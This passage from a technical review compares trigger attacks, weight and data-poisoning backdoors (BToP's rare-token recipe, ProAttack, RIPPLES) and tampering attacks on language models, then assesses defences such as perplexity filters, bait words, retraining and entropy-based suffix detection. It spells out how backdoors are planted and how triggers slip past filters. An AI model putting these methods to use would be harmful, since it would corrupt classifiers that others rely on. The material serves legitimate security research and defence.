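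The pattern may also depend on where the attacker puts the tokens. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that when the searched tokens came before the request, attention in most layers stayed on the request even though the attack succeeded. But they measured raw attention from the reply, so their result doesn't directly contradict the dominance scores. Neither study covers classifiers that fill in a blank. The blocking experiment could be repeated on RoBERTa by cutting attention from the blank to an AToP trigger, but the trigger could still act indirectly by changing the vectors of the review's own words.

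### Obeying a suffix or reacting to its words

A suffix might also work because the model treats it as an instruction. Wu and colleagues' work left this possibility open because their suffixes are unpublished. Liu and colleagues tested it on Jev, the commercial decision model, by adding an instruction that marked the boundary of the document. This should have reduced the suffixes' effect if Jev were following them as instructions, but the number of flipped answers rose from 122 to 155 out of 264.

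Liu and colleagues also asked for a true-or-false answer and a choice between named options in the same request. A model that obeyed a suffix should change both answers, but the original suffixes changed none of the choices. On two datasets, suffixes made for the named options flipped 37% of those answers and only 3% of the true-or-false ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that particular words affect particular kinds of answer, regardless of any instruction they contain. This resembles the SNLI result, but nobody outside the company can check it against Jev's training data.

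### Which explanations can be true together

The attention and displacement accounts describe two steps of one process, since attention carries the trigger's influence to the position where it moves the vector. The geometric account adds a claim about where the vector ends up. None of the three explains why some words have this effect and others don't. Two possible explanations are artefacts in the classifier's training examples and web-page residue in the pre-training text. Because these concern different stages of training, both could be true of the same classifier. A classifier trained on 32 reviews has little chance to learn artefacts from them, so the pre-training text is the more likely source in that case.

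Meade and colleagues' triggers failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2 pre-trained on the same text, which is hard to explain by training data. Part of what a trigger exploits may therefore be specific to one model's weights. Wallace and colleagues saw signs of this on a smaller scale. Removing any word from a reading-comprehension trigger weakened it on the original model, but removing certain words raised its success on "why" questions from 49.7% to 72.9% on another model.

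*Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared how language models process handwritten and machine-generated prompts and found deep differences at every stage, but did not explain why the machine-generated ones work so well. To separate the influence of the data from that of the weights, one could train several copies of a small model on the same text, each from different random starting weights, and search for triggers on one copy. The triggers should work on all the copies if they exploit the text, but only on the searched copy if they exploit an accident of its weights.

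## Prompt attacks compared with attacks that involve fine-tuning

The phrase "fine-tuning-based attack" can mean two things. It can mean that an attacker adds a trigger to the input of a conventional classifier, which its builder fine-tuned with a new layer and no template. This raises the question of whether a classifier without a template is harder to mislead. The phrase can also mean that the attacker does the fine-tuning and so changes the model's weights, which raises the question of how much more an attacker can do by changing weights than by adding text.

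### AToFT, a search aimed at the marker

A conventional classifier has no blank and reads its label from the vector at a marker in front of the text, so Xu and colleagues aimed a new search at the marker and called it AToFT. They tried two objectives. One makes the pre-trained model less likely to predict the marker at its own position, much as AToP makes a hidden word less likely. The other, which they used for their published results, looks for the trigger that moves the marker's vector as far as possible:

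$$\max_t \sum_{x \in D} \lVert F(x) - F(x, t) \rVert_2$$

Here $F(x)$ is the pre-trained model's vector at the marker for passage $x$, and $F(x, t)$ is the vector at the marker after the attacker adds trigger $t$.

They then tried the triggers on conventional classifiers built from RoBERTa-large for the same six tasks as AToP. The table shows attack success rates.

| Task | Clean accuracy | 3 random words | AToFT, 3 tokens | 5 random words | AToFT, 5 tokens |
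|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.5% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Fake news | 86.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Hate speech | 81.5% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| IMDB | 80.0% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| SST | 78.1% | 7.7% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| News topics | 86.1% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Average | 82.9% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 9.3% |

On conventional classifiers, five-token triggers beat random words by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 32 points for AToP on prompt-based classifiers. Three-token triggers did slightly worse than random words. Random text also flipped fewer of the conventional classifiers' correct predictions, 7.0% compared with 17.7% for the prompt-based classifiers.

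Both kinds of classifier had about the same average clean accuracy, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. A difference in training data might, but Xu and colleagues do not state how many examples the conventional classifiers were trained on. Those classifiers' 78.1% accuracy on SST suggests the number was small, since Gao and colleagues got 81.4% from a conventional classifier trained on 16 examples per class.

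### Why these triggers fail

Xu and colleagues plotted the marker's vector with and without a trigger, before and after fine-tuning. Adding the trigger barely moved the vector, but fine-tuning moved it a long way. They conclude that conventional fine-tuning weakens the triggers by shifting this vector.

Their two observations could also have different causes. If the trigger hardly moves the vector even in the pre-trained model, there was little effect for fine-tuning to erase, and the search failed. This is plausible because RoBERTa is pre-trained to predict hidden ordinary words and is never trained to make a prediction at the marker. Measuring how far the trigger moves the vector before and after fine-tuning would distinguish the two causes, but the researchers give only a two-dimensional plot.

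To change a label, the trigger must also shift the vector towards the boundary between labels. In a prompt-based classifier, the label words already have vectors from pre-training, so the direction that separates "good" from "bad" exists during the search, even though the attacker doesn't know it. In a conventional classifier, the new layer starts as random numbers, and that direction takes shape only when the builder trains the layer. If the direction were unrelated to the trigger's shift, a shift of 10 units in 1,024 dimensions would move the vector only about 0.25 units towards or away from the boundary on average. Real vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so the true figure is probably higher, but a large shift could still leave most labels unchanged.

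### Searching on the finished classifier

Conventional classifiers are easy to mislead when the attacker can use the classifier itself to search for triggers. Subhash and colleagues did this with their DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Five-word triggers lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 10% on negative ones. Ten-word triggers lowered it to 0.4% on positive reviews and 1.6% on negative ones.

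Some of this damage may come from openly positive or negative words, if the search could include them. But the drops are much larger than the one Arockiaraj and colleagues got from "bad bad bad", and Wallace and colleagues got large drops even after excluding sentiment words.

| Classifier | Trigger searched on the pre-trained model | Trigger searched on the classifier itself |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 49.9% (AToP, six tasks) | Not tested in these experiments |
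| Conventional | 9.3% (AToFT, six tasks) | At least 97% on positive and 89% on negative reviews (DistilBERT, five words) |

The AToFT experiment therefore shows resistance only to triggers found before fine-tuning. This helps a builder who keeps the finished classifier private, unless a trigger from a similar classifier transfers to it. It would be of little use to a builder who publishes the weights.

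A search on a finished prompt-based classifier is still untested. If it also succeeded nearly every time, the two kinds of classifier would differ only in how well they resist an attacker who lacks access to them. If it succeeded less often, the template would provide some protection against a fully informed attacker.

### Altered texts instead of triggers

Nookala and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on AdvGLUE, the collection of human-checked altered texts. They built every classifier in their main comparison on ALBERT-xxlarge, a relative of BERT. The table gives averages over six tasks. The classifiers in every row but the first used 64 labelled examples per class.

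| Training method | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on altered texts | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, full training set | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Conventional, few-shot | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| Prompt-based, few-shot | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| Prompt-based, several templates | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| Prompt-based, with unlabelled texts added | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

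The conventional few-shot classifier is the most robust by the last column, but it had less accuracy to lose because it was the worst on the original texts. Four of the tasks have two classes and two have three, so guessing would get about 44% right on average. Of its accuracy above that level, the conventional few-shot classifier lost about 70%, the plain prompt-based one 81% and the fully trained one 69%. The conventional few-shot and plain prompt-based classifiers had almost the same accuracy on the altered texts, so the template mainly helped on the original ones.

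The choice of pre-trained model made a larger difference. With the same prompt-based method and 64 examples per class, a classifier built on BERT-large got 29.9% of the altered SST-2 sentences right, while one built on RoBERTa-large got 58.8% right.

Nookala and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who searched on the victim's own model might get different results. They chose AdvGLUE because its creators had removed invalid examples, which made up to 90% of what automatic attacks produced.

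### BToP plants a response in the weights

AToP's attacker has to find a weakness that the model already has. With BToP, the backdoor attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker creates one:

1. The attacker chooses six rare tokens as triggers: "cf", "mn", "bb", "qt", "pt" and "mt".
2. The attacker assigns each trigger a fixed target vector. For RoBERTa-large, this vector has 1,024 numbers and consists of a pattern such as (1, 1, −1, −1) repeated 256 times. There are six ways to arrange two 1s and two −1s, one for each trigger.
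3. The attacker takes 30,000 sentences from Wikitext, hides words in them, and trains the model for one pass on two losses at once.
4. The attacker publishes the altered model, and someone downloads it and fine-tunes a prompt-based classifier on it.
5. The attacker adds one of the tokens to a text and submits it to that classifier.

The joint loss in step 3 is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \mathcal{L}_B$. The first part, $\mathcal{L}_P$, is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words, which keeps the model working normally on ordinary text. The second part is

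$$\mathcal{L}_B = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{(x', y) \in D'} \lVert F_B(x', t_i) - v_i \rVert_2$$

where $K$ is the number of triggers, $v_i$ is the target for trigger $t_i$, and $F_B(x', t_i)$ is the vector at the blank when the text contains that trigger. This loss falls as the vector at the blank approaches the target, whatever the rest of the text.

The choice of targets matters because the attacker doesn't know which labels the victim will use. The six target patterns form three pairs of opposites, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). Suppose "good" scores 3 points more than "bad" when the vector at the blank is $v$. If the scores are products of the form $w \cdot h$, "good" scores 3 points less than "bad" when the vector is $-v$. One trigger in the pair makes the classifier output "good" and the other "bad", even though the attacker chose both before the task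 existed. This holds only approximately because fine-tuning changes the model a little.

### Twice the success, under a generous rule

BToP's average success rate was 99.5%, compared with 49.9% for AToP's position-sensitive five-token triggers on the same tasks. BToP's rate ranged from 98.1% on IMDB to 100% on news topics. The spread between templates was at most 3.1 points for BToP, compared with 7 to 38 points for the AToP triggers.

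Counting an attack as successful if any one trigger works also helps BToP, which has six triggers to AToP's three. If each backdoor trigger always forces the same label, the success rate of nearly 100% on two-class tasks depends on having a trigger for each label. This is a small obstacle in practice, because the attacker can learn which label each trigger produces from a few test submissions and then needs only one attempt per text.

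The success rate is less informative for tasks with more classes. On the four news topics, two triggers that force two different topics are enough for a score of 100%, because at least one of those topics will be wrong for any article. An attacker who wants the classifier to answer "sports" needs a trigger that forces that answer, and six fixed vectors may not include one. This measure therefore can't establish the abstract's claim that triggers can "totally control" a classifier.

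A builder would have trouble noticing the backdoor by testing accuracy. On fake reviews, clean accuracy was 85.9% with the original model and 83.8% with the altered one, a difference no larger than the usual variation between templates.

Unlike AToP's triggers, the backdoor did not weaken when the builder used more training data. This is probably because the training examples almost never contain a token like "cf", so fine-tuning does little to change the model's trained response to it. AToP's triggers do not rely on a trained response.

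### Backdoors that enter through the training examples

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the victim's training data. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, introduced ProAttack, which uses the template itself as the trigger. The attacker wraps some training examples of one class in a special template and all the others in a different one. Every label stays correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. The model learns to associate the special template with that class, and the attacker can then get that label for any text by wrapping it in the template.

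In few-shot tests on SST-2, the attack's success rates ranged from 96.5% to 100% across four pre-trained models, but it required poisoning a large share of the small dataset. With 16 examples per class on BERT-large, two poisoned examples gave a success rate of 12.8%, barely above the classifier's ordinary error rate of 11.8%. Six gave 84.2%, and eight, which is half the examples in that class, gave 96.5%.

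Zhao and colleagues point out that the attacked few-shot models are often more accurate than models trained without a template. But their accuracy on SST-2 was 7 to 14 points lower than that of clean models trained with a template, a drop that a careful builder might notice. With full training sets, clean accuracy hardly changed and the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

The attacker has to influence the templates both in training and later in use. As with PromptAttack, an ordinary user who only submits text cannot do this.

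Attacks on the weights are older than prompt-based classifiers. In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig published RIPPLES, a weight-poisoning attack that plants responses to rare words in a pre-trained model so that they survive fine-tuning. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, RIPPLES succeeded 100% of the time on film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics, and reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Conventional fine-tuning can therefore leave a planted response intact, although it made AToFT's triggers almost useless.

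In the same comparison, BToP had success rates between 91.5% and 99.9% on full training sets. This would be strong evidence that BToP survives even heavy fine-tuning if the researchers tested the original attack, but they may have tested something else under that name. Their example BToP input contains "Videos Loading Replay", an AToP trigger, and they list BToP among attacks that mislabel training examples. The original attack uses single rare tokens and doesn't change the task's labels.

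Planted triggers can also work on large language models, as well as small classifiers. The survey *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor with trigger words in several parts of the prompt, which reached a 100% success rate on LLaMA-7B with little effect on accuracy.

| | AToP | BToP | ProAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The public pre-trained model and plain text | A victim who builds on the attacker's copy of the model | Influence over the templates in training and in use |
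| Cost | A search over 512 passages for each trigger | One training pass over 30,000 sentences | In the few-shot BERT test, about 8 of 32 training examples |
| Persistence | Lasts while builders use the same pre-trained model | Stays in the altered model and in classifiers built on it | Stays in the one classifier trained on the data |
| Choice of label | None during the search | The attacker tests the triggers and picks one | The attacker chooses in advance |
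| Effect of more training examples | Weakens the attack | Little effect up to 128 per class | At least 99% success on full training sets |

AToP and BToP require similar amounts of compute. A search for one five-token AToP trigger tests about 4,000 versions on 16 passages each, or 64,000 runs of the model. That takes roughly as much compute as a training pass over 30,000 sentences.

AToP and BToP differ much more in the access they require. AToP can work on any new or existing classifier built on the official RoBERTa-large, while BToP works only on classifiers built on the attacker's altered copy. Suppose all the attacker's targets use one of these two models. If BToP succeeds 99.5% of the time on the altered copy, and AToP would succeed 49.9% of the time across all targets, BToP flips more predictions overall only if more than half of the targets use the altered copy. Against handwritten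 templates, where the five-token AToP triggers averaged 32.9%, about a third would be enough. Most builders who download a well-known model from its developer are not exposed to BToP.

### Prompts and fine-tuning on the same chat models

An attacker can change the weights of an openly released chat model and run the altered copy without involving a victim, usually to recover something the developer tried to suppress. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared this with prompt attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. They trained 64 of these versions to "unlearn" hazardous biology knowledge, using eight methods, and took the last from the developers of one of those methods.

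The researchers ran five prompt attacks, including greedy coordinate gradient search and AutoPrompt, and made each prompt universal, meaning it had to work on every question. They also ran six attacks that changed the model's weights or internal vectors. They measured the results on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets about 25% right.

The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest prompt attack on each version raised its score by 4.5 points on average, and by 14 at most. The strongest attack on each version's weights or internal vectors raised its score by 34 points on average, bringing seven of the eight versions back to between 57% and 71%.

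The best prompt attack raised the original model's score by 5 points, although that model had unlearned nothing. A typical gain of 4.5 points may therefore just reflect a better prompt rather than recovered knowledge. Tampering raised the original model's score by only 1 point, so the much larger gains on the other versions probably come from knowledge that was still in the weights, not knowledge the attack added.

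On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack. On 60 of the 65, it matched or beat prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 training steps. One unlearning method, TAR, mostly resisted them, but it had also left the model barely able to write fluently, so its resistance is of little practical use.

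These 65 tests are not fully independent, because most of the versions are successive snapshots from eight training runs, and all of them started from the same model. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern for jailbreaks on nine fine-tuned versions of that model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, but say other models may behave differently.

The two kinds of attack also seem to exploit related weaknesses. Three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks. Che and colleagues also used the results of four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompt attacks, and the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. A developer can therefore learn something about how a model will respond to unknown prompts by testing how easily tampering with its weights restores what training was supposed to remove.

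### A hidden trait that searched prompts can reach

Fine-tuning can also give a model a bad trait that its developer then tries to hide. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026), Africa and Holmes tested whether prompts could bring such a trait back. They built on inoculation prompting, a method for training on data that contains harmful examples. The developer puts a system prompt such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before every harmful example. The model learns to link the bad advice to that prompt, and gives much less of it when the prompt is absent. The weakness is that any user can type the prompt.

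Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a new token, which they removed from the model's vocabulary before release. They tested this on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models with 27 to 32 billion weights. For sports and finance advice, none of the 21 handwritten prompts in their main comparison raised the danger score more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then ran a gradient search for a system prompt, with full access to the model's weights. The table shows the share of answers that gave believable dangerous advice under the most effective of three prompts found this way.

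| Advice | Model | Original model | Trained with an English prompt | Trained with the removed token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Qwen | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Sports | Gemma | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Sports | OLMo | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| Finance | Qwen | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Finance | Gemma | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| Finance | OLMo | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

The search brought the trait back on Gemma and OLMo but not on Qwen. The Qwen sports result is weak evidence of resistance because the search had little effect even on the version trained with an English prompt, which should have been an easy target. The finance result is stronger evidence because the search worked on the English version and failed on the other version. The researchers ran the search on only one trained copy of each model per topic.

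Unlike triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes", all 18 of these prompts contained a request for wrong or misleading advice among unreadable tokens, so the models were at least partly following an instruction. The original models rarely gave believable dangerous advice when given the same prompts, which suggests that the harmful training had left behind an ability that the request could activate. Prompts found on the English version of Gemma also worked on the other version, producing believable dangerous advice in 44% of sports answers and 41% of finance answers. An attacker may therefore not need the weights of the exact model under attack.

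Someone with the weights and the removed token's embedding can restore the trait more directly, by putting the token back. When Africa and Holmes did this, the trait returned, which confirms that training had hidden it rather than erased it. They also tested GRAFT, a method that stores what the model learns from harmful examples in separate weights and deletes those weights before release. Searched prompts then produced believable dangerous advice in at most 2.5% of answers. But on Gemma, deletion also removed much of what the developer wanted to keep. The training examples also taught the desired habit of including historical background, which appeared in only 13% of Gemma's sports answers after deletion, compared with 89% with the removed token.

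## Detecting and resisting triggers

A classifier's builder can defend against triggers by deleting suspicious words before the classifier reads a text, or by training the classifier to resist them. Deletion looks promising against AToP's odd-looking triggers.

### Deleting words that don't belong

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a word filter as a defence against backdoors. The idea is that an inserted word usually makes a text harder to predict. A language model computes the perplexity of the whole text, $p_0$, and then its perplexity without the $i$-th word, $p_i$. In the notation of *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), that word's suspicion score is

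$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means that the text is less surprising without the word. The filter deletes words whose scores are above a threshold.

If every word's probability is 1/10, 1/100 and so on, the perplexity is 10 raised to the average number of zeros in the denominators. Suppose an attacker inserts "quartz" into "A warm funny film", and the five words have invented probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/100,000, 1/1,000 and 1/10. The denominators have 12 zeros in total, an average of 2.4 per word, so the perplexity is $10^{2.4}$, or about 251.

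| Deleted word | Zeros for the remaining words | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 3, 1 | 1,000 | −749 |
| warm | 1, 5, 3, 1 | 316 | −65 |
| quartz | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 32 | +219 |
| funny | 1, 2, 5, 3 | 562 | −311 |
| film | 1, 2, 5, 3 | 562 | −311 |

Only "quartz" has a positive score, so the filter deletes it and restores the original sentence.

The same filter can damage a clean review. "A warm funny film" has a perplexity of 32, and deleting either adjective lowers it to 22, so a filter that deletes every word with a positive score would remove both and leave "A film", which expresses no opinion. A threshold of 50 would keep both adjectives and still delete "quartz".

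A filter that tests one word at a time can also miss trigger words that often occur together. Suppose adding "Related Articles" to the end of the clean sentence raises its perplexity from 32 to 100. The language model gives "Related" a probability of 1 in 100,000, but gives "Articles" 1 in 10 because it follows "Related". Without "Related", "Articles" would also have a probability of 1 in 100,000. Deleting either word alone therefore raises the perplexity to 158, so the filter keeps both. LinkPrompt's triggers could survive the filter for the same reason, because its fluency loss favors words that are likely to follow one another.

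The filter works less well on long texts. In a 234-word review, the average length on IMDB, one word with a probability of 1 in 100,000 among words that average 1 in 100 raises the perplexity by only about 3%. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed to stop attacks on IMDB. ONION was also slow, averaging 1.52 seconds per text, because the language model has to process the text again for every word. According to *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), the filter also works poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure rather than a word.

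### Two tests with different results

Xu and colleagues tested a simpler version of the filter on AToP and BToP. They deleted every word whose removal lowered the perplexity at all, so they needed no separate data to choose a threshold. Xu and Wang kept a threshold but did not report its value. Both teams measured perplexity with GPT-2 large, whereas the original ONION used the smallest GPT-2 model, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) notes.

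| | Xu and colleagues | Xu and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion rule | Any fall in perplexity | A change beyond a threshold |
| Triggers tried per text | Three for AToP, six for BToP | One, according to the formula |
| Position of the blank | Before or after the text | After the text |
| Five-token AToP, film reviews | 62.6% → 14.4% | 62.6% → 41.6% |
| Five-token AToP, hate speech | 51.1% → 17.9% | 57.2% → 45.6% |
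| Accuracy lost, film reviews | 2.5 points | 9.79 points |
| Accuracy lost, hate speech | 5.0 points | 15.93 points |

(The AToP rows show success rates before and after filtering. Those for Xu and colleagues are for the position-sensitive triggers.)

In the test by Xu and colleagues, the filter stopped most AToP attacks. With the filter, AToP succeeded less often than random five-word strings had without it, which was roughly 30% of the time on both tasks. The researchers did not test random strings with the filter, so it is unclear whether the searched triggers kept any advantage over them.

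BToP kept a success rate of 79.7% on film reviews and 87.9% on hate speech after filtering. This is surprising, because a lone "cf" in a film review should be easy to find. It may be partly because the attacker has several attempts. If three of the six backdoor tokens force the label the attacker wants, and each independently survives the filter 41% of the time, at least one survives in about 80% of cases. A surviving backdoor token also works on its own, while an AToP trigger may fail once the filter has deleted part of it.

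The figures from the two papers can't be averaged or used to rank the filters, because the papers used different templates, deletion rules and numbers of attempts. Their equal starting rates of 62.6% on film reviews are a coincidence.

The accuracy losses are also hard to reconcile. With the same language model, a filter with a positive threshold deletes only some of the words that Xu and colleagues' filter would delete, so it should stop fewer triggers but do less harm to clean text. Xu and Wang's filter did stop fewer triggers, but it reduced accuracy by three to four times as much.

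One possible explanation is that their threshold was negative, or that it applied to rises in perplexity as well as falls. Xu and Wang write that the filter deletes a word if the "impact" of removing it is large enough, which could mean a change in either direction. The filter would then delete words the sentence needs, such as "film" in the example. Differences in the classifiers or test texts could also contribute.

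### Can a filter make a trigger stronger?

Xu and Wang reported separate results for their stronger and weaker LinkPrompt triggers. The table shows the success rates after filtering, with the change in points in brackets.

| Task | Trigger length | AToP | LinkPrompt, stronger | LinkPrompt, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3 | 27.8% (−24.5) | 31.7% (−20.7) | 25.8% (−4.2) |
| SST-2 | 5 | 41.6% (−21.1) | 46.1% (−53.7) | 63.5% (+12.5) |
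| SST-2 | 7 | 39.2% (−48.7) | 58.1% (−15.9) | 68.2% (+17.0) |
| Hate speech | 3 | 50.1% (−29.1) | 35.2% (−42.9) | 44.0% (+4.3) |
| Hate speech | 5 | 45.6% (−11.7) | 45.1% (−27.9) | 51.5% (+13.7) |
| Hate speech | 7 | 43.0% (−31.7) | 50.8% (−25.3) | 49.3% (+5.9) |

The weaker triggers had a higher success rate after filtering than before in five of the six rows. Xu and Wang suggest that these triggers are more natural, and see the result as a limitation of this kind of filter. But evading the filter can't by itself explain the increase, because the success rate would stay the same if the filter missed the trigger and left the rest of the text unchanged. The filter must have changed the text, and the loss of clean accuracy suggests that it often deleted words the classifier needed.

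By a rough calculation, this damage could raise the attack success rate by between 5 and 6 points on film reviews and by about 12 points on hate speech. On film reviews, the filter lowered accuracy by 9.79 points. If accuracy started at about 85.5%, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the filter alone turned at least 11% of correct predictions into errors. The weaker five-token triggers had left 49% of correct predictions unflipped. The estimate assumes that the filter also turned 11% of those into errors, and that these errors counted as successful attacks.

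On these assumptions, damage accounts for most of the 13.7-point gain on hate speech but less than half of the 12.5-point gain on film reviews. The rest could come from reviews that lost some opinion words and became easier for the trigger to flip. The filter could also have deleted a word that was weakening the trigger. Filtering the same texts without a trigger, and counting only predictions that were still correct, would separate the filter's damage from the trigger's effect.

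The large drops in success rate among the stronger triggers are also ambiguous. On hate speech, the success rates in the table ranged from 38% to 79% before filtering and from 35% to 51% afterwards. If the outcome after filtering depends little on the original trigger, the success rates of strong triggers will fall the most and those of weak ones will rise, regardless of how natural the triggers are.

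The rates after filtering are a better measure of resilience than the changes, because the triggers' rates before filtering were so different. The average LinkPrompt trigger beat AToP in five of the six rows, by 1 to 24 points. This is some evidence that linked words survive the filter better, though the damage to the texts makes it hard to tell by how much. Xu and Wang suggest using a large language model to judge whether a sentence makes sense, instead of relying on perplexity alone.

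Developers can also make AToP less effective without deleting anything from the input, by training on more examples or putting a few words around the blank.

### Bait words and retraining

Another way to catch universal triggers is to plant bait for the attacker's search. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, trained classifiers to associate selected bait words with a particular label. An attacker searching for a trigger for that label should then find the bait or something like it, which a detector can recognise. In most cases the method detected up to 99% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean texts. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) reported triggers that escaped detection.

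Bait words work best when the attacker searches on the protected classifier. An AToP attacker searches on the public pre-trained model, where the builder has planted no bait, so this defence would probably miss many AToP triggers.

Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to make the classifier itself more resistant. They trained a sentiment classifier and then repeated three steps:

1. They searched for triggers that made the current classifier call negative reviews positive.
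2. They put triggers from the collection in front of some or all of the training reviews.
3. They retrained the classifier on these reviews, with or without the original ones.

They repeated this 100 times, which took about two hours, with up to five passes over the training data in each round.

| Training | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 82.47% | 3.04% |
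| Original reviews, plus triggers on 60% of reviews | 78.74% | 32.94% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on all reviews | 78.03% | 32.94% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.88% | 48.83% |

By these figures, retraining lowered the attack success rate from at least 96% to at least 42%. The paper's abstract reports a smaller improvement, with accuracy rising from 12% to 48%. The 12% matches the accuracy under Arockiaraj and colleagues' best grammatical trigger in a separate experiment, so the abstract may be comparing different attacks.

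Another limitation of the table is that Arockiaraj and colleagues measure accuracy only on the class under attack. All the percentages match whole numbers of correct answers on the 428 negative sentences in the development set. A classifier that had simply become more likely to answer "negative" would therefore improve on both measures.

The search had no rule against openly positive words, and in an earlier experiment it found the trigger "vividly thought-provoking captivating". A classifier that learns to ignore such words at the start of a review might also misread real praise, so accuracy on positive reviews is especially important here. Arockiaraj and colleagues don't report that accuracy after retraining, and they don't test triggers that make positive reviews look negative.

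The researchers were surprised that the classifier did best without the original reviews, and they suggest that the original weakness came from the dataset. But each setting appears only once in the table, and they note that results varied considerably from round to round. In a shorter trial of 20 rounds, accuracy under attack ended between 11% and 23%, depending on the settings. The method clearly helps against this search for this label, but it has not been tested on prompt-based classifiers.

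### Finding fluent prompts by the model's uncertainty

A perplexity filter is unlikely to catch a machine-generated prompt that reads as smoothly as ordinary text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) instead tracked a chat model's uncertainty about the next token, aiming to detect the suffixes that attackers add to harmful requests.

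At each position $t$, the model assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every token $v$ that could come next. The entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If 100 tokens are equally likely, it is 4.6. Entropy depends on how many next tokens the model gives a substantial probability, whereas perplexity measures how improbable the text's actual tokens are.

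The detector compares the user's text with the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. It takes the median entropy over the system prompt as the normal level and the typical distance from that median as the scale. For each token of the user's text, it then computes $Z_t$, the number of scale units by which the entropy exceeds the normal level, and updates a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

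The total can't fall below zero, so a long ordinary passage can't offset the increase from a later suffix. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 4 and six successive values of $Z_t$ are 0.2, −0.5, 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.1. The running totals are 0.2, 0, 1.2, 2.1, 3.5 and 4.6. No single value is very unusual, but the rise persists long enough to set off the alarm at the sixth token. The last zero was at the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix starts at the third.

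Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each model, they used 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts with about the same spread of perplexity as the more fluent attacks, so a prompt's overall perplexity was no better than chance at distinguishing attacks from harmless text.

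The entropy detector was compared with windowed perplexity, which looks for surprising stretches of a few tokens. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67 on this test. The entropy detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and windowed perplexity scored between 0.74 and 0.83 with the best window size for each model. The largest difference was on Llama-2-7B, where the entropy detector scored 0.82 and windowed perplexity 0.74. On Vicuna-7B their scores were nearly equal.

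Most of the gain came from the running total. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of the actual tokens' surprise scored 0.87, better than a running total of entropy. Scoring each token separately gave 0.73 for surprise and 0.70 for entropy. Perplexity-style measures can therefore still detect fluent attacks if the detector looks for a lasting change. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

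False alarms are the main practical problem. About a fifth of the detector's alarms on Llama-2-7B came from harmless prompts, even though half of the test prompts were attacks. On a separate, smaller set, the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged between 18% and 29% of harmless prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in 100 were an attack, it would raise between 21 and 34 false alarms for every attack it caught, and blocking every flagged prompt would make a public chat service unusable.

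The detector is more useful for deciding which prompts need a closer look. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated this with 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, by sending only the prompts it flagged as suspicious to Llama-Guard. This cut calls to the first version of Llama-Guard by 42.2% without lowering the F1 score. They chose the threshold for flagging prompts after comparing results on the same data, so the reduction could be smaller on new traffic.

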